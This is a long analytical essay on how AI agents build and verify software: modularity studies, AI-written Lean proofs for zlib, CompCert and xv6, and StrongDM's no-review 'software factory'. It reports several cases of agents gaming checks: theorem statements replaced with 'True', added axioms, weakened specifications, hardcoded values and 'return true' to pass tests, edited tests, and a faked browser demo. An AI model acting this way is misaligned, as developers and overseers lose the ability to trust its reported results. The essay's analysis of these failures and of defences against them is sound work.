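Most programs that claim to be modular fall short of this. Jackson's example is a blogging site where readers can mark articles as favourites. Programmers usually write one group of modules for users and another for articles, but favourites don't naturally belong to either. In one program that he and his colleagues examined, the code for favourites was split between the two. Jackson would give favourites a module of their own, which he calls a *concept*. Concepts do not refer to one another. They are connected by short rules called *synchronizations*, such as "when an article is deleted, delete its comments too". An AI writing a synchronization needs the specifications of the concepts it connects but not their code.

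Jackson's students have used language models to build working software this way. One generated the server side of a clone of the discussion site Hacker News, and another, Eagon Meng, did the same for a blogging application. The models wrote the concepts easily but needed several attempts at some synchronizations. *What You See Is What It Does* (Meng and Jackson, 2025) presents the method as an answer to programmers' complaints that AI changes often break earlier features. The students' applications show that the method can work, but not that it works better than conventional modules would with the same model.

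### How structure affects coding agents

An AI should do better when it can see more of a program at once if Wang and colleagues are right, but when it can concentrate on one part if Jackson is right. No experiment has compared a modular program with the flat one that Wang and colleagues describe, but several studies from 2026 provide indirect evidence.

AI agents still struggle with large systems, even though they can read so much. *LoLBench* (2026) tested 28 agents on long tasks in large software systems, and the best, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, completed 14% of the tasks. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so the figure is probably higher now.

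More context can even slow an agent down. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested agents on rebuilding existing programs from documentation and a copy that they could run but not read. After an agent had worked for 8 to 12 hours and its progress had slowed, the researchers either let it continue or started a fresh session with the same code and an empty conversation. The fresh sessions made faster progress over the next hour in all six comparisons. In one, the old session spent that hour on syntax highlighting, the only open item in its notes, and six hours later it passed no more tests than before. The fresh sessions checked more of the program and gained 10 to 20 tests within half an hour. In the other five comparisons, the final scores were close.

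Agents seem to use less structure than people do, or at least they did until recently. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same kind of rebuilding task. Among the more successful attempts, the typical AI program had three files, while the human original had 15. The models also wrote fewer and longer functions. *Evaluating LLM-Based 0-to-1 Software Generation in End-to-End CLI Tool Scenarios* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues cite *ProgramBench* when they suggest that some boundaries may be unnecessary. But no model in *ProgramBench* rebuilt any program completely, so the results show how the models arranged their code, not whether the arrangement was good.

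Newer models also arrange code differently. In their longest runs, Lyu and colleagues compared two generations of OpenAI's models on three difficult programs. They let each agent choose its own approach, and they tried teams in which a main agent assigned separate modules to subagents. The table shows the median for the three programs.

| | One agent, GPT-5.6 Sol | One agent, GPT-6.1 Sol | Team, GPT-6.1 Sol | Original program |
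|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 1 | 21 | 26 | 99 |
| Functions | 113 | 331 | 616 | 1,671 |
| Average lines per function | 33 | 30 | 21 | 18 |
| Hidden tests passed | 75.2% | 92.2% | 94.0% | 100% |

The newer model used more files without being told to. It is also better in many other ways, so the extra files may not have caused its higher score, and it may use them only because it has become better at imitating human habits. Still, if modules mainly got in the way of capable AI, one would expect the newer model to use fewer files.

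Modular code did clearly better on one of the three programs, a tool for displaying differences between files. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the single agent put all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team wrote 22 files and finished well ahead, even at equal cost. This comparison is based on one run of each kind. When Lyu and colleagues told a single agent to divide the work by module in the same way, the instruction accounted for at most a quarter of the team's lead after four hours.

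Many failures came from changes to code that everything else depended on. While one team was rebuilding a compiler, its main agent added a check that rejected any text string followed by a line break, which every import line in the language contains. The agent then ran 27 tests of its own, but each used a one-line program, so all of them missed the fault. Among the breakages that Lyu and colleagues could explain, such changes caused 15 of 22 in the teams' runs and 15 of 27 in the single agents' runs. An agent that can see the whole program can still overlook the effects of a change, which is a good reason to limit how far those effects can spread.

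The best evidence for Wang and colleagues' proposal comes from the same study. A team rebuilding the programming language Lua gave each of its nine standard libraries to a separate agent. Some libraries needed access to a record of which functions were running, but no agent had provided it. This accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that the single agent's program passed and the team's program failed. Boundaries did keep the agents from something they needed, as in the story about expiry dates. A better interface would have solved the problem once somebody noticed what was missing.

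In her Thoughtworks essay, Servile suggested that companies could now measure the cost of badly designed code from their AI bills. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) measured something close to this in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* They made a tidy and a messy version of each of six programs, with both versions behaving the same, and ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 33 tasks, ten times on each version. It passed about the same share of hidden tests on both, 91.3% on tidy code and 92.1% on messy code. On tidy code it read 7% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the tool they used to define tidiness.

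The savings were largest on tasks that involved several modules, where the agent read 11% fewer tokens. There was no saving on tasks centred on one complicated piece of code. In one case, the tidying helped because it replaced two enormous functions with short, clearly named ones that the agent could find by searching. In another, it added small functions around the complicated code without changing that code, and the agent read 8% more. *Making Software Meaningful* (2026) offers a plausible explanation: dividing a program into pieces makes it modular only if each piece has a coherent purpose.

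Stronger models may depend less on tidy code. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to improve the design of 5,000 Python programs without changing what the programs did. They rated how easily people could understand each program, using a measure sold by the employer of two of the researchers. All five mid-sized models broke the clearer programs less often. The best of them, Qwen, broke 19% of the clear programs and 28% of the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model tested, broke 13% and 16%, a difference that could be due to chance. The programs had at most 120 lines, so the study provides little evidence about modules.

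Standard measures of structure may also miss what matters most. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, gave AI agents a series of changes to make to either human-written code or an AI version that passed the same tests. The agents usually did worse on the AI code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Differences in the starting code's complexity and length mostly failed to explain this gap. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors explained it better. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old, but the result suggests that AI agents don't automatically write code that suits other AI agents.

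Together these studies slightly favour Jackson's view. Good structure usually saves an agent work and sometimes improves the result, but it does harm when it separates things that belong together. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) gives some support for giving AI its own way of working with code. It describes an interface through which agents edit named parts of a program instead of raw text, which reduced calls to the model by up to 20%. But the interface depends on the program having named parts, so it adds a layer for machines without removing the structure that people use.

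### What people would still control

Wang and colleagues would keep a layer for human governance, separate from the one in which the AI works, because software operates in a legal and economic world where people have to answer for it. Engineers would control the software indirectly, by setting the decay rates, the thresholds and the limits that the AI must not cross. They could no longer review every line, and people would lose some understanding of the program, so a second AI model would translate the program's state into approximations that people could follow.

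Engineers would find it hard to choose good settings from an approximate translation. The engineer who sets λ for the payment program has to know that one workaround matters only in October. If the translation leaves that out, the engineer has no readable original to check it against.

Wang and colleagues also admit that their signals can only make a bad change less likely, which they say isn't good enough for medical devices, financial ledgers or aircraft controls. They leave the design of absolute limits to future research. The payment program maintains a financial ledger, so by their account the three mechanisms would not be enough for it.

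Chen and Cheng (2026) have a similar worry about AI ignoring a program's history, but they propose the opposite design in *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development*. They expect an AI to drift towards patterns common in its training data, so they turn a team's conventions into automatic checks that block any code that breaks those conventions. They used 28 such checks, one of which enforces 188 rules, to build a project management system. The AI can rewrite its code until it passes, but people must approve any changes to the checks. People also decide whether the specification still fits the world in which the software has to work.

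## Code regenerated from formal specifications, and the proved copy of zlib

Chen and Cheng would leave people in charge of the specification and the checks that enforce it. Adam Chlipala, an MIT computer scientist who specialises in formal verification, would give people little control beyond that. In a 2026 essay, he argued that code should become disposable. An organisation would keep a formal specification of what each program must do, and machines would rewrite the code from scratch whenever the specification changed, with nobody auditing the result.

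### Keeping the specification and discarding the code

Chlipala sees this as continuing a long trend. He quotes a 1962 conference report on the idea that "managers can now do their own programming". That idea was about the first high-level programming languages, whose compilers produced the machine instructions that programmers had previously written by hand. Programmers now seldom look at those instructions, and Chlipala expects them to treat today's code the same way. He sees a specification and an implementation as higher- and lower-level descriptions of one program, and thinks an organisation should store the highest-level description from which its tools can reliably produce the rest.

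Software would then be easier to change. If researchers discovered a new way for programs to leak secrets, a company could add a rule against it to its specifications and regenerate all its code. It could adopt a faster algorithm in the same way. Chlipala thinks the tools may need a few more years, after which regenerating a large program might cost about as much as a software subscription does today.

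All this depends on the specification being so complete that any program meeting it is acceptable. Chlipala illustrates the standard with a government that splits each software project between two contractors who are bitter rivals. One writes the specification, and the other may deliver any program that meets it, so the first has to assume that the second will read every line in the least charitable way. If the specification is complete enough, the government doesn't need to trust whoever writes the program. An AI would take the second contractor's place, and it wouldn't matter much whether the AI was careless or even malicious.

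People would control such software only through its specification. The machine would write the code and choose its modules and data structures, since any design that met the specification would be acceptable. Chlipala wants automation to move into earlier stages of development, and he calls for "absolute minimization of the need for human oversight" while the code is regenerated. He does not say in the essay who should write the specifications or who may change them.

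### The vending machine

Many programmers already give AI a specification in English and treat that document as the new source code. Chlipala doubts that this will ever allow fully automatic regeneration of code, because English is ambiguous. His example is a requirement that, while a vending machine still has product X, when a customer presses the button for X and inserts its price, the machine shall dispense one X. The requirement follows a template called EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, which gives "while", "when" and "shall" exact meanings. The phrases between those words are still ordinary English, and an AI could misread them by accident or on purpose. Some tools translate such requirements into more precise ones over several steps, but people then have to check each step for mistakes, which brings back the bottleneck Chlipala wants to remove.

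The English leaves some questions open, such as whether a customer who pays once and presses the button twice should get two cans. Let *s* be the number of cans left, *c* the money inserted and *p* the price. A formal rule might be that pressing the button when *s* > 0 and *c* = *p* dispenses one can, reduces *s* by 1 and sets *c* to 0. Because *c* is then 0, the rule doesn't require a can at the second press.

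However, like the English version, the formal rule covers only what the machine must do when the customer has paid. A hostile contractor could deliver a machine that gives a free can to anyone who presses the button, and it would meet the specification. Writing a requirement in logic removes ambiguity, but somebody still has to notice what the requirement leaves out.

### Objections and replies

Some readers of the essay thought Chlipala was too strict about what counts as a verifier. Language models can check programs too. They make more mistakes than a proof checker, but they can judge requirements that are hard to put into logic. StrongDM, for example, has an AI judge how its software handled a scenario. One reader added that if the same model wrote and read an English specification, its interpretation might be quite predictable. However, a model that did both jobs could miss the same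 problems in each. Chlipala agreed that people may be happy with a fallible verifier where security isn't critical. He added that a proof assistant such as Lean should be able to verify any correct program if a person or an AI can write the proof.

Another reader recommended telling the AI to imitate a programmer with a near-perfect security record. Chlipala asked whether anyone had tested this rigorously, and whether it would still work if an attacker had tampered with the documentation the AI was reading. The reader conceded that the method was very flawed.

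Chlipala argues against relying on language models partly because they are slow. They work through long chains of steps, each of which must wait for the last, so regenerating all of a company's code would take a long time. He hopes that methods based on logic can do some of this work in parallel at a much lower cost. When a reader suggested that special chips would solve the problem, he replied that they would speed up each step without shortening the chain. So far the evidence favours a mixture of the two approaches. The large proofs of 2026 described below are in formal logic, as he wants, but general-purpose language models wrote them.

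He also expects businesses to simplify the parts of the world they automate, which would make requirements easier to state. One reader objected that the world is becoming more convoluted as well as more standardised, and that standards take work to maintain. Chlipala considers it an open question how AI will affect this.

### A compression library with a proof

The best-known test of whether AI can produce proved software involves zlib, a library that makes data smaller and later restores it exactly. Jean-loup Gailly and Mark Adler wrote it in C in the 1990s, and it's now part of countless programs. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert it to Lean with little human guidance. Claude had no special training in proofs. De Moura describes four steps:

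1. Claude wrote a clear and readable Lean version of the zlib format, including DEFLATE, the compression method at its core.
2. The Lean version passed the original library's tests.
3. Claude stated the library's main properties as theorems and proved them.
4. Claude began a faster version, with a proof that it always gives the same results as the readable one. This step was still unfinished in February 2026.

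The main theorem says that compressing any data and then decompressing the result gives back the original data. Let *C*(*d*, *ℓ*) be the result of compressing the data *d* at level *ℓ*, which sets how hard the program tries to save space. Let *D* be the decompressor, which returns either "ok" with some data or an error. Then, for every *ℓ* and every *d* shorter than 2³⁰ bytes,

*D*(*C*(*d*, *ℓ*)) = ok *d*

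The theorem covers far more cases than anyone could test, including more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible files of a thousand bytes.

The limit of 2³⁰ bytes, or one gibibyte, comes from the method of proof, not from compression. Lean requires a guarantee that a function that calls itself will finish before anything can be proved about it. One way to provide that guarantee is a counter, known as fuel, that falls at every step. Claude chose a size limit that ensured the fuel would last, and de Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have found a way to avoid the limit. The program may well work on larger files, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

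Senjak (2018) had already done something similar, formalising the compression standard in Coq, a proof system since renamed Rocq, and proving that a compression algorithm and its decompressor were inverses. As far as Senjak knew, nobody had done this before. The 2026 work was new because a general-purpose AI did it mostly by itself.

### Two functions that do nothing

Suppose the compressor and decompressor both return their input unchanged, so that *C*(*d*, *ℓ*) = *d* and *D*(*x*) = ok *x*. Then *D*(*C*(*d*, *ℓ*)) = *D*(*d*) = ok *d*. These functions satisfy the theorem, even without the size limit, but they don't save any space, and the decompressor can't read files compressed by other zlib programs.

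Test results show that Claude's library doesn't use this cheat. But Chlipala's second contractor could, so the round-trip theorem is far from sufficient as a specification for safely regenerating zlib. A fuller specification would need several more requirements, some of which are hard to state as theorems.

| Requirement | Do the two copying functions meet it? | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Decompression restores the original | Yes | Proof |
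| The output follows the zlib format | No | Proof, given a formal description of the format |
| The decompressor reads files from other zlib programs | No | Proof, given the same description |
| Ordinary files become much smaller | No | Measurement on real files |
| The program is fast | Yes | Measurement on real machines |

A formal description of the format would close most of the gap, though someone would have to check that it matched the published standard, which is written in English. Compressed size is harder to specify. A specification can't require the compressor to shorten every file, because there are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones. If every string became shorter, two of them would have to share the same compressed version, and the decompressor couldn't tell which to restore. A compressor is useful because the files people actually have are not random, which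 no theorem about the program can prove.

For cases like this, De Moura suggests the shortcut of using a simple, slow, obviously correct program as the specification. The AI then proves that a fast program always gives the same answers, as in the fourth step of the zlib project. This approach makes the specification far more complete, but a person has to read the simple program and agree that it is correct, so some code stays under direct human control.

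### A tested compiler and a proved one

Anthropic's C compiler shows how far an AI can get with tests alone. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote it from scratch. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in fees, they had 100,000 lines of Rust that could compile the Linux operating system for three families of processor. Nobody had proved that the compiler's translations were correct, and compiling Linux, though a demanding test, can't rule out a mistranslation of some combination of instructions that Linux doesn't use. According to de Moura, the agents had also written fixed values into the compiler's code to pass tests.

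CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, shows that such a proof is possible. Its theorem is roughly that if the compiler succeeds in translating a program, and the original program can't go wrong, then the translation does only what the original allowed. The first verified version took about three person-years of work over five years. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one expert directing many AI agents moved the core of the current version to Lean in about six weeks. The agents completed all 4,908 proofs on the project's list.

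The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, leaving most proofs for later. In 1,091 cases they had replaced the statement with "True", which is a valid statement in Lean and trivial to prove, so the code compiled without errors. Other agents found the problem when they compared the translation with the original. Without that comparison, the project could have ended with hundreds of valid proofs that established nothing. Checking and repairing the statements accounted for about 59% of all the text the models processed, far more than writing the proofs did.

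CompCert's theorem also has a trivial solution, a compiler that rejects every program, because the theorem applies only when compilation succeeds. This is one reason Wang, Chen and colleagues also ran the new compiler on real programs, including the database SQLite. They compared its intermediate results with those of the original on 18,807 programs and found no differences.

They then tried something closer to Chlipala's proposal. They gave an agent running GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to make the compiled programs faster while keeping the main theorem true. The agent chose its own improvements to the compiler's internal design, wrote the code and proved it correct without further human help. It added three new stages to the compiler, and the running time of 29 test programs was 11.7% lower than with the original CompCert. They also had to set a separate limit on compilation time, because the theorem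 doesn't limit how long the compiler takes.

### What a proof costs now

The seL4 kernel is the standard example of how much work verification used to take. Kleppmann puts the verification at 20 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, puts the whole project at about 25 person-years, including the design, the code and a good deal of new research. The proof covered only 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, and left out the assembly code and the code that starts the machine. According to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), the engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the kernel.

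The same essay describes a small trial in which a programmer wrote a decoder in Lean for Zstandard, a newer compression format, and asked several language models to prove four properties of a table the decoder builds. The models succeeded in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. They had to change some of the code to make it easier to reason about, and the finished decoder was ten times slower than the usual one.

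A much larger proof followed within weeks. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude to verify xv6, a small operating system that universities use for teaching. Xv6 is about the size of seL4 but runs on several processor cores at once, which makes proofs harder because the cores can interfere with one another.

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
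| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Who wrote the proof | People | AI agents, directed by two researchers |
| Time | About 20 person-years | 102 days |
| Lines of proof and related definitions | 200,000 | 1.27 million |

The two researchers could have spent at most about seven months of combined working time, less than a thirtieth of the effort on seL4. They paid under $3,000 for Claude, plus computer rental. But the two proofs establish different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel follows a full description of its behaviour. The main xv6 theorem is about the text on the screen. If a user types a command to print "hello world", only "hello world" or one of a few error messages may appear. However, the xv6 proof starts from the machine instructions and a detailed model of the processor, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

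Along the way, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found ten bugs in the kernel and one in a program that runs on it. One of these bugs was unlikely to show up in ordinary testing. The kernel didn't switch on a processor feature at startup, but the emulator everybody used for testing switched it on automatically.

The most useful result for Chlipala's argument is that agents could repair proofs after the code changed. The researchers altered and recompiled xv6 26 times, and each time instructions moved in memory and many proofs stopped working. Agents typically repaired the proofs in 35 minutes, with two short requests from a person. The slowest repair took about 12 hours, in a case where the intended behaviour had changed as well as the code. If proofs take this little work to redo, developers no longer have to leave a proved program unchanged to protect the work that went into it.

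Two tests from 2026 suggest that AI can't yet do this for every program. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) gave an AI prover from Amazon 30 minutes for each of 2,000 statements about working Rust programs. It proved 52.7% of them. Some of the others may be false, so the figure may understate its ability. *Vero* (2026) asked agents to write both code and proofs for 43 multi-module programs. The best agent completed 27, and ten were too hard for all of the agents. The agents were good at individual proofs but struggled mostly with organising a large body of them.

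### What people still supplied

Both large projects needed people, but for different things. Wang, Chen and colleagues sorted the 1,071 messages that their expert sent to the agents and found that nearly nine in ten were about organising the work, while only three contained a technical idea. The xv6 researchers, by contrast, had to intervene repeatedly in the design of the proof. For example, when the agents tried to verify the file system, they reasoned about the individual bytes on the disk, and the proofs became too complicated to finish. The agents succeeded after the researchers made them start by introducing the ideas of a file and a directory.

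The difference probably comes from what each project started with. CompCert already had a proof that people had designed, and the agents had to rebuild it in another language. The xv6 project had the code but no existing proof to follow. Claude's zlib also had a published standard, a working C program and a set of tests to work from. None of these projects shows an AI producing a large program from a formal specification alone, which is what Chlipala has in mind.

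The xv6 agents also sometimes broke the rules to finish their proofs. One agent missed a bug in a function it was trying to prove correct, and it changed the function and added an axiom, a statement that the proof system accepts without proof. Others weakened specifications to make their proofs easier. Kaashoek and Zeldovich reduced this by putting each specification in a separate file from its proof, so that the agents could see which files they were not supposed to change. This resembles Chen and Cheng's rule that an AI may rewrite the code but not the checks.

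A theorem meant to show that files survive a power failure caused more trouble. It assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it proved nothing about saved files. The proof checker would never have rejected it for this. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full. Late in the project, they asked an agent to archive the notes on finished work, and it replied that the work on this theorem wasn't finished. The researchers then corrected the theorem.

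### Faults outside the proof

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a programmer's attempt in April 2026 to break the Lean version of zlib. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified, then asked Claude to attack it. Claude ran 16 fuzzers on the library for about 19 hours. They tested more than 105 million inputs and found no memory errors in the proved code.

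They did find two faults elsewhere. The first was in the ZIP archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file could be labelled as containing several exabytes of data, and the program would run out of memory trying to make room for it.

The second was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on while it runs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime asked for *n* + 24 bytes of memory. It did the addition with 64-bit numbers, which go back to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If *n* was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum came to 23. The runtime then set aside 23 bytes and allowed the program to write far more. This is the same kind of error as the 16-bit one in Firefox. The proofs about zlib assumed that the runtime worked, so they could not reveal this error.

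Some of the good result is due to Lean itself, which prevents most memory errors in any program, proved or not, much as Rust does. The original zlib lacks that protection. The release notes on its home page, zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* (2026), list nine security fixes to the main library in November 2026 alone. One fault could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte block of memory. Several of the nine were in functions that do more than plain compression and decompression, so a round-trip theorem would not have covered them.

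A fault in the proof system would be worse, because it could make false theorems look true. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes something close to this. Lean has a function that extracts a piece of a text. For an extremely distant position, the function's mathematical definition gives an empty result, but its compiled version returned the entire text. Lean can optionally accept the output of compiled code as part of a proof, which made it possible to prove that the same piece of text was both empty and not empty. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a few lines were enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem.

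Lean's developers corrected the fault within five days. The small checker at the centre of Lean had worked correctly. It had been set to accept the compiler's results without checking them, and Lean included this in its list of the proof's assumptions. People who rely on proofs therefore need to inspect those assumptions. Wang, Chen and colleagues inspected the assumptions behind more than 75,000 definitions and theorems and found only Lean's three standard axioms.

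These cases support much of de Moura's argument for an independent proof checker. He adds that a company selling both the AI and the checker would have a conflict of interest, since it would profit when its own AI passed. The Lean project's slides list versions of its checker in C++, Rust and Lean, and anyone can submit another for comparison. De Moura leads Lean's development, so he has an interest too, but his argument would apply equally to a rival system.

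Independent checkers can't detect an inaccurate description of the world. The xv6 proof relies on a model of the hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared that model with an emulator and two processor designs and found 35 differences. For example, the model's disk carried out requests in order, whereas the emulator's sometimes didn't. Similarly, an encryption program can compute the right answer every time and still reveal its secret key, because it takes slightly longer for some keys than for others. De Moura points out that a proof can rule this out, but only if it describes the program in enough detail to include timing.

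### Who decides what "correct" means

To control software through specifications, people need to be good at writing them, and *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they are. The researchers examined a collection of 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a human-written formal specification. With the help of three AI systems, they found that 80 of the specifications were arguably wrong. The collection's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings. Many of the specifications were too weak, like the vending machine rule, and allowed answers that the English ruled out.

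In another 13 problems, the AI's specification and the person's specification disagreed, but both were reasonable readings of the English. A proof can't show which one is right, because that depends on what somebody wanted the code to do.

The AI systems did well at writing specifications. The best produced one that seemed valid for nearly 99% of the problems, although that figure rests mainly on the AI's own judgement. So there is a case for letting AI write the formal specification and asking people to approve it. But people might approve formulas they can't follow, just as some reviewers now approve code without understanding the details. De Moura suggests that AI could explain specifications in plain language. That would help, but the explanation would be in the ambiguous English that Chlipala wants to avoid, and it would come from the system that people are trying to control.

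A specification of a real system may not be much shorter than its code, which would leave people a lot to approve. To know what the main xv6 theorem means, a person has to understand 4,627 lines of definitions as well as the official model of the processor, while the kernel itself has only 6,657 lines. More than half of the definitions describe the machine, and other projects could reuse them.

Writing a specification can also reveal behavior that nobody had decided on. In xv6, the command to stop process number zero marked an unused slot in the kernel's process table, so some later process would die as soon as it started. This broke none of the kernel's internal rules, and the researchers could have written a specification that allowed it. That specification would have been strange, so they changed the kernel instead.

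De Moura asks who should make such decisions for a medical device or a voting system, where a specification expresses values as well as logic. He doesn't think formal methods can answer this. Their advantage is that people can read and dispute a public specification, whereas the same choices are hard to find in code. For the payment program, no proof can settle whether an agreed overdraft counts as money in the account, so the bank has to decide, perhaps with its customers and regulators. Someone on its side must also understand the formula well enough to notice that it approves a payment of −£50.

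## StrongDM's ban on human code review

Chlipala would let people stop reading code once machines could prove that it met a complete specification. A team at StrongDM stopped reading code in July 2025, without any proofs. StrongDM sells software that controls who may use a business's servers and databases, so a fault could let the wrong person in. Justin McCarthy, its co-founder and chief technology officer, formed the team with two engineers, Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan. McCarthy (2026) made their method public that February in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. The method's two main rules are that humans must not write code or review it.

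### How the factory divides the work

The team calls its method a *software factory*. People decide what a program should do, which situations it must handle and which limits it must stay within. AI agents then write the code, run it and keep changing it until the results are good enough. According to StrongDM's *Factory*, people only state what they want and make "systems-level" corrections. If a program doesn't work as intended, they change the specification or the factory and let the agents rewrite the code. This is level 5 on Shapiro's scale, where people's control is wholly indirect.

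The ban on handwritten code began as an experiment. McCarthy thought it was worth trying because of a version of Claude 3.5 that Anthropic released in October 2024. With earlier models, mistakes had piled up during long tasks until the program stopped working. More work by an agent improves a program only if the agent repairs more faults than it introduces, and McCarthy believes that agents began to do this with the new version of Claude.

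### Why ordinary tests failed

The agents didn't get very far without tests. They did better once they had them, but they soon began to take shortcuts. One was to write "return true", an instruction that makes a piece of code give the result "true" whatever its input.

Suppose a test of the payment program checks that a customer with £100 can spend £80. Code that approves every payment would pass. A second test, which checks that the program refuses £120, would catch this, but an agent could then rewrite the code to refuse exactly £120 and approve everything else. It could instead change the second test to expect approval, because the tests were in the same codebase as the program.

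The team considered larger tests that exercise a whole program instead of one small part. An agent can cheat on those too if it can see them. The tests were also too rigid, because much of the team's software contains language models. Such a program can word a good answer in many ways, and a test that checks for one wording will reject the rest.

The team therefore turned to *scenarios*, which describe somebody using the program from beginning to end. A scenario might describe a new employee who joins the finance team, asks for the budget spreadsheet and receives it, but cannot open the payroll. A language model reads what happened and judges whether the user got what they needed.

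The team often keeps its scenarios outside the codebase, where the agents writing the program can't read or change them. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set, the data that AI developers keep out of training to test whether a model has learned anything general. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) compares this approach to hiring outside testers who try hard to break a product, which is expensive but works well.

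Hiding the scenarios from the agents prevents the crudest forms of cheating, but the protection weakens with repeated use. The agents keep changing the program in response to the results, so it can end up fitted to those scenarios even if the agents never see them. The usual remedy in machine learning is a second holdout set that nobody uses until the end. A software factory could similarly keep some scenarios unused until it decides whether to release the program. McCarthy doesn't say whether StrongDM's team did this.

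### The satisfaction score

A program that contains a language model may behave differently each time, so one run of a scenario isn't enough. The team runs the scenarios many times and calculates what it calls *satisfaction*, the fraction of all the runs that would probably satisfy the user. If the judge accepts *J* runs out of *N*, then

satisfaction = *J* / *N*

Suppose the judge accepts 940 of 1,000 runs, so satisfaction is 94%. Each of the other 60 counts as one failure, whether the program sent a welcome message twice or let a dismissed employee into the payroll system.

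Most of the 60 failures could also come from one scenario. If the agents run each of 20 scenarios 50 times, the program could fail every run of the scenario in which an employee leaves the company, fail ten other runs, and still score 94%. Separate scores for each scenario would reveal this, and a separate limit on dangerous failures would prevent good results elsewhere from offsetting them.

The judge can be wrong as well. If only 900 of the runs were satisfactory and the judge accepted all of those and 40 of the 100 bad ones, the score would still be 94%. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the method is circular, because AI both writes the code and decides whether it works, so the AI writer and the AI judge may share a blind spot. People could estimate the judge's error rate by checking a sample of its decisions. This wouldn't break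 StrongDM's rules, since they would be reading the results and not the code.

Uses that no scenario covers are harder to address. Running the same 20 scenarios another thousand times makes the score more precise but doesn't cover any new uses. This is a particular problem for security software, because most user stories end with the user getting what they wanted, while attackers do things that no honest user would try. The team could also write scenarios about attackers, but only for attacks that a person or a model had thought of.

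### Copies of Okta, Jira and Slack

The software Willison saw managed people's permissions across several online services, including Okta (logins), Jira (task tracking) and Slack (workplace messaging). Testing on the real services would have been slow and awkward, because their owners limit how many requests a customer can make, charge for some requests and block accounts that seem abusive. Some kinds of failure would also have been dangerous or impossible to test there.

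So the team had its agents build working copies of these three services and of Google Docs, Drive and Sheets. It calls the collection the Digital Twin Universe. The agents could run thousands of scenarios an hour on the copies, cause failures on purpose and repeat a run under identical conditions.

According to Willison, they made a copy of a service by giving an agent the full public documentation of its API, the interface through which other programs use it. The agent wrote a program that imitated the interface, then added simple screens so that people could look at it. Taylor later explained that they also used the popular client libraries for each service, the ready-made code outside programmers use to connect to it. They wanted every library to work with the copy exactly as it does with the original. Finally, according to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team compared each copy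 with the live service until it stopped finding differences.

In the demonstration, Willison was most impressed by a stream of simulated employees introducing themselves in the copy of Slack, each about to need access to other simulated systems. McCarthy says engineers had long wanted copies like these but never asked for them, because they knew their managers would refuse to pay. This is a good argument for the factory, because it shows that the speed of AI programmers can be used to build better checks as well as more code. Few human teams would have built six imitation services just to test one product.

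But some differences can remain after a team stops finding new ones. The xv6 researchers found 35 differences between their model of the hardware and the systems they compared it with. Suppose the real Okta takes ten seconds to withdraw a dismissed employee's permissions, while the copy does it at once. The program could pass every scenario and still leave the employee ten seconds to download the payroll. The real services also change, so the team has to keep repeating its comparisons.

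Agents can misuse simulations too. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes an agent that produced a convincing video of a feature working before a code change and failing after it. Luu suspected something was wrong and tried the same steps by hand. The agent had faked the result by building an artificial browser environment that showed the expected failure. StrongDM built its copies openly and for a good reason, but somebody still has to check some of the results against the real services.

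### The evidence on quality

There is good evidence that the factory can produce working software. When Willison visited in October 2025, the three-month-old team already had the copies, the simulated users and its own coding agent.

The team has also released two of its programs. It published Attractor, the agent at the centre of the factory, as three documents with no code. Anyone who wants the program can give the documents to a coding agent to write it. This is close to Chlipala's idea of disposable code, except that the specification is in English. The other program, cxdb, stores the history of conversations with AI models. Its 32,200 lines of code are public, so outsiders can review them, although StrongDM's own engineers agreed not to.

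However, none of this shows how often the factory's software fails. McCarthy's essay reports no counts of defects or security incidents, no comparison with a team that reads its code, and no satisfaction score for any product. To judge whether the ban was safe, a customer would want to know how many serious faults reached users over a given period, how long each lasted, and how much harm it did.

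A satisfaction score alone wouldn't help such a customer much. According to an essay from Stanford Law School, no industry standard defines a sufficient score, and there is no established method for auditing software that agents have tested on copies of other services. The essay also notes that the usual contracts still disclaim most responsibility for faults, even though nobody has read the code.

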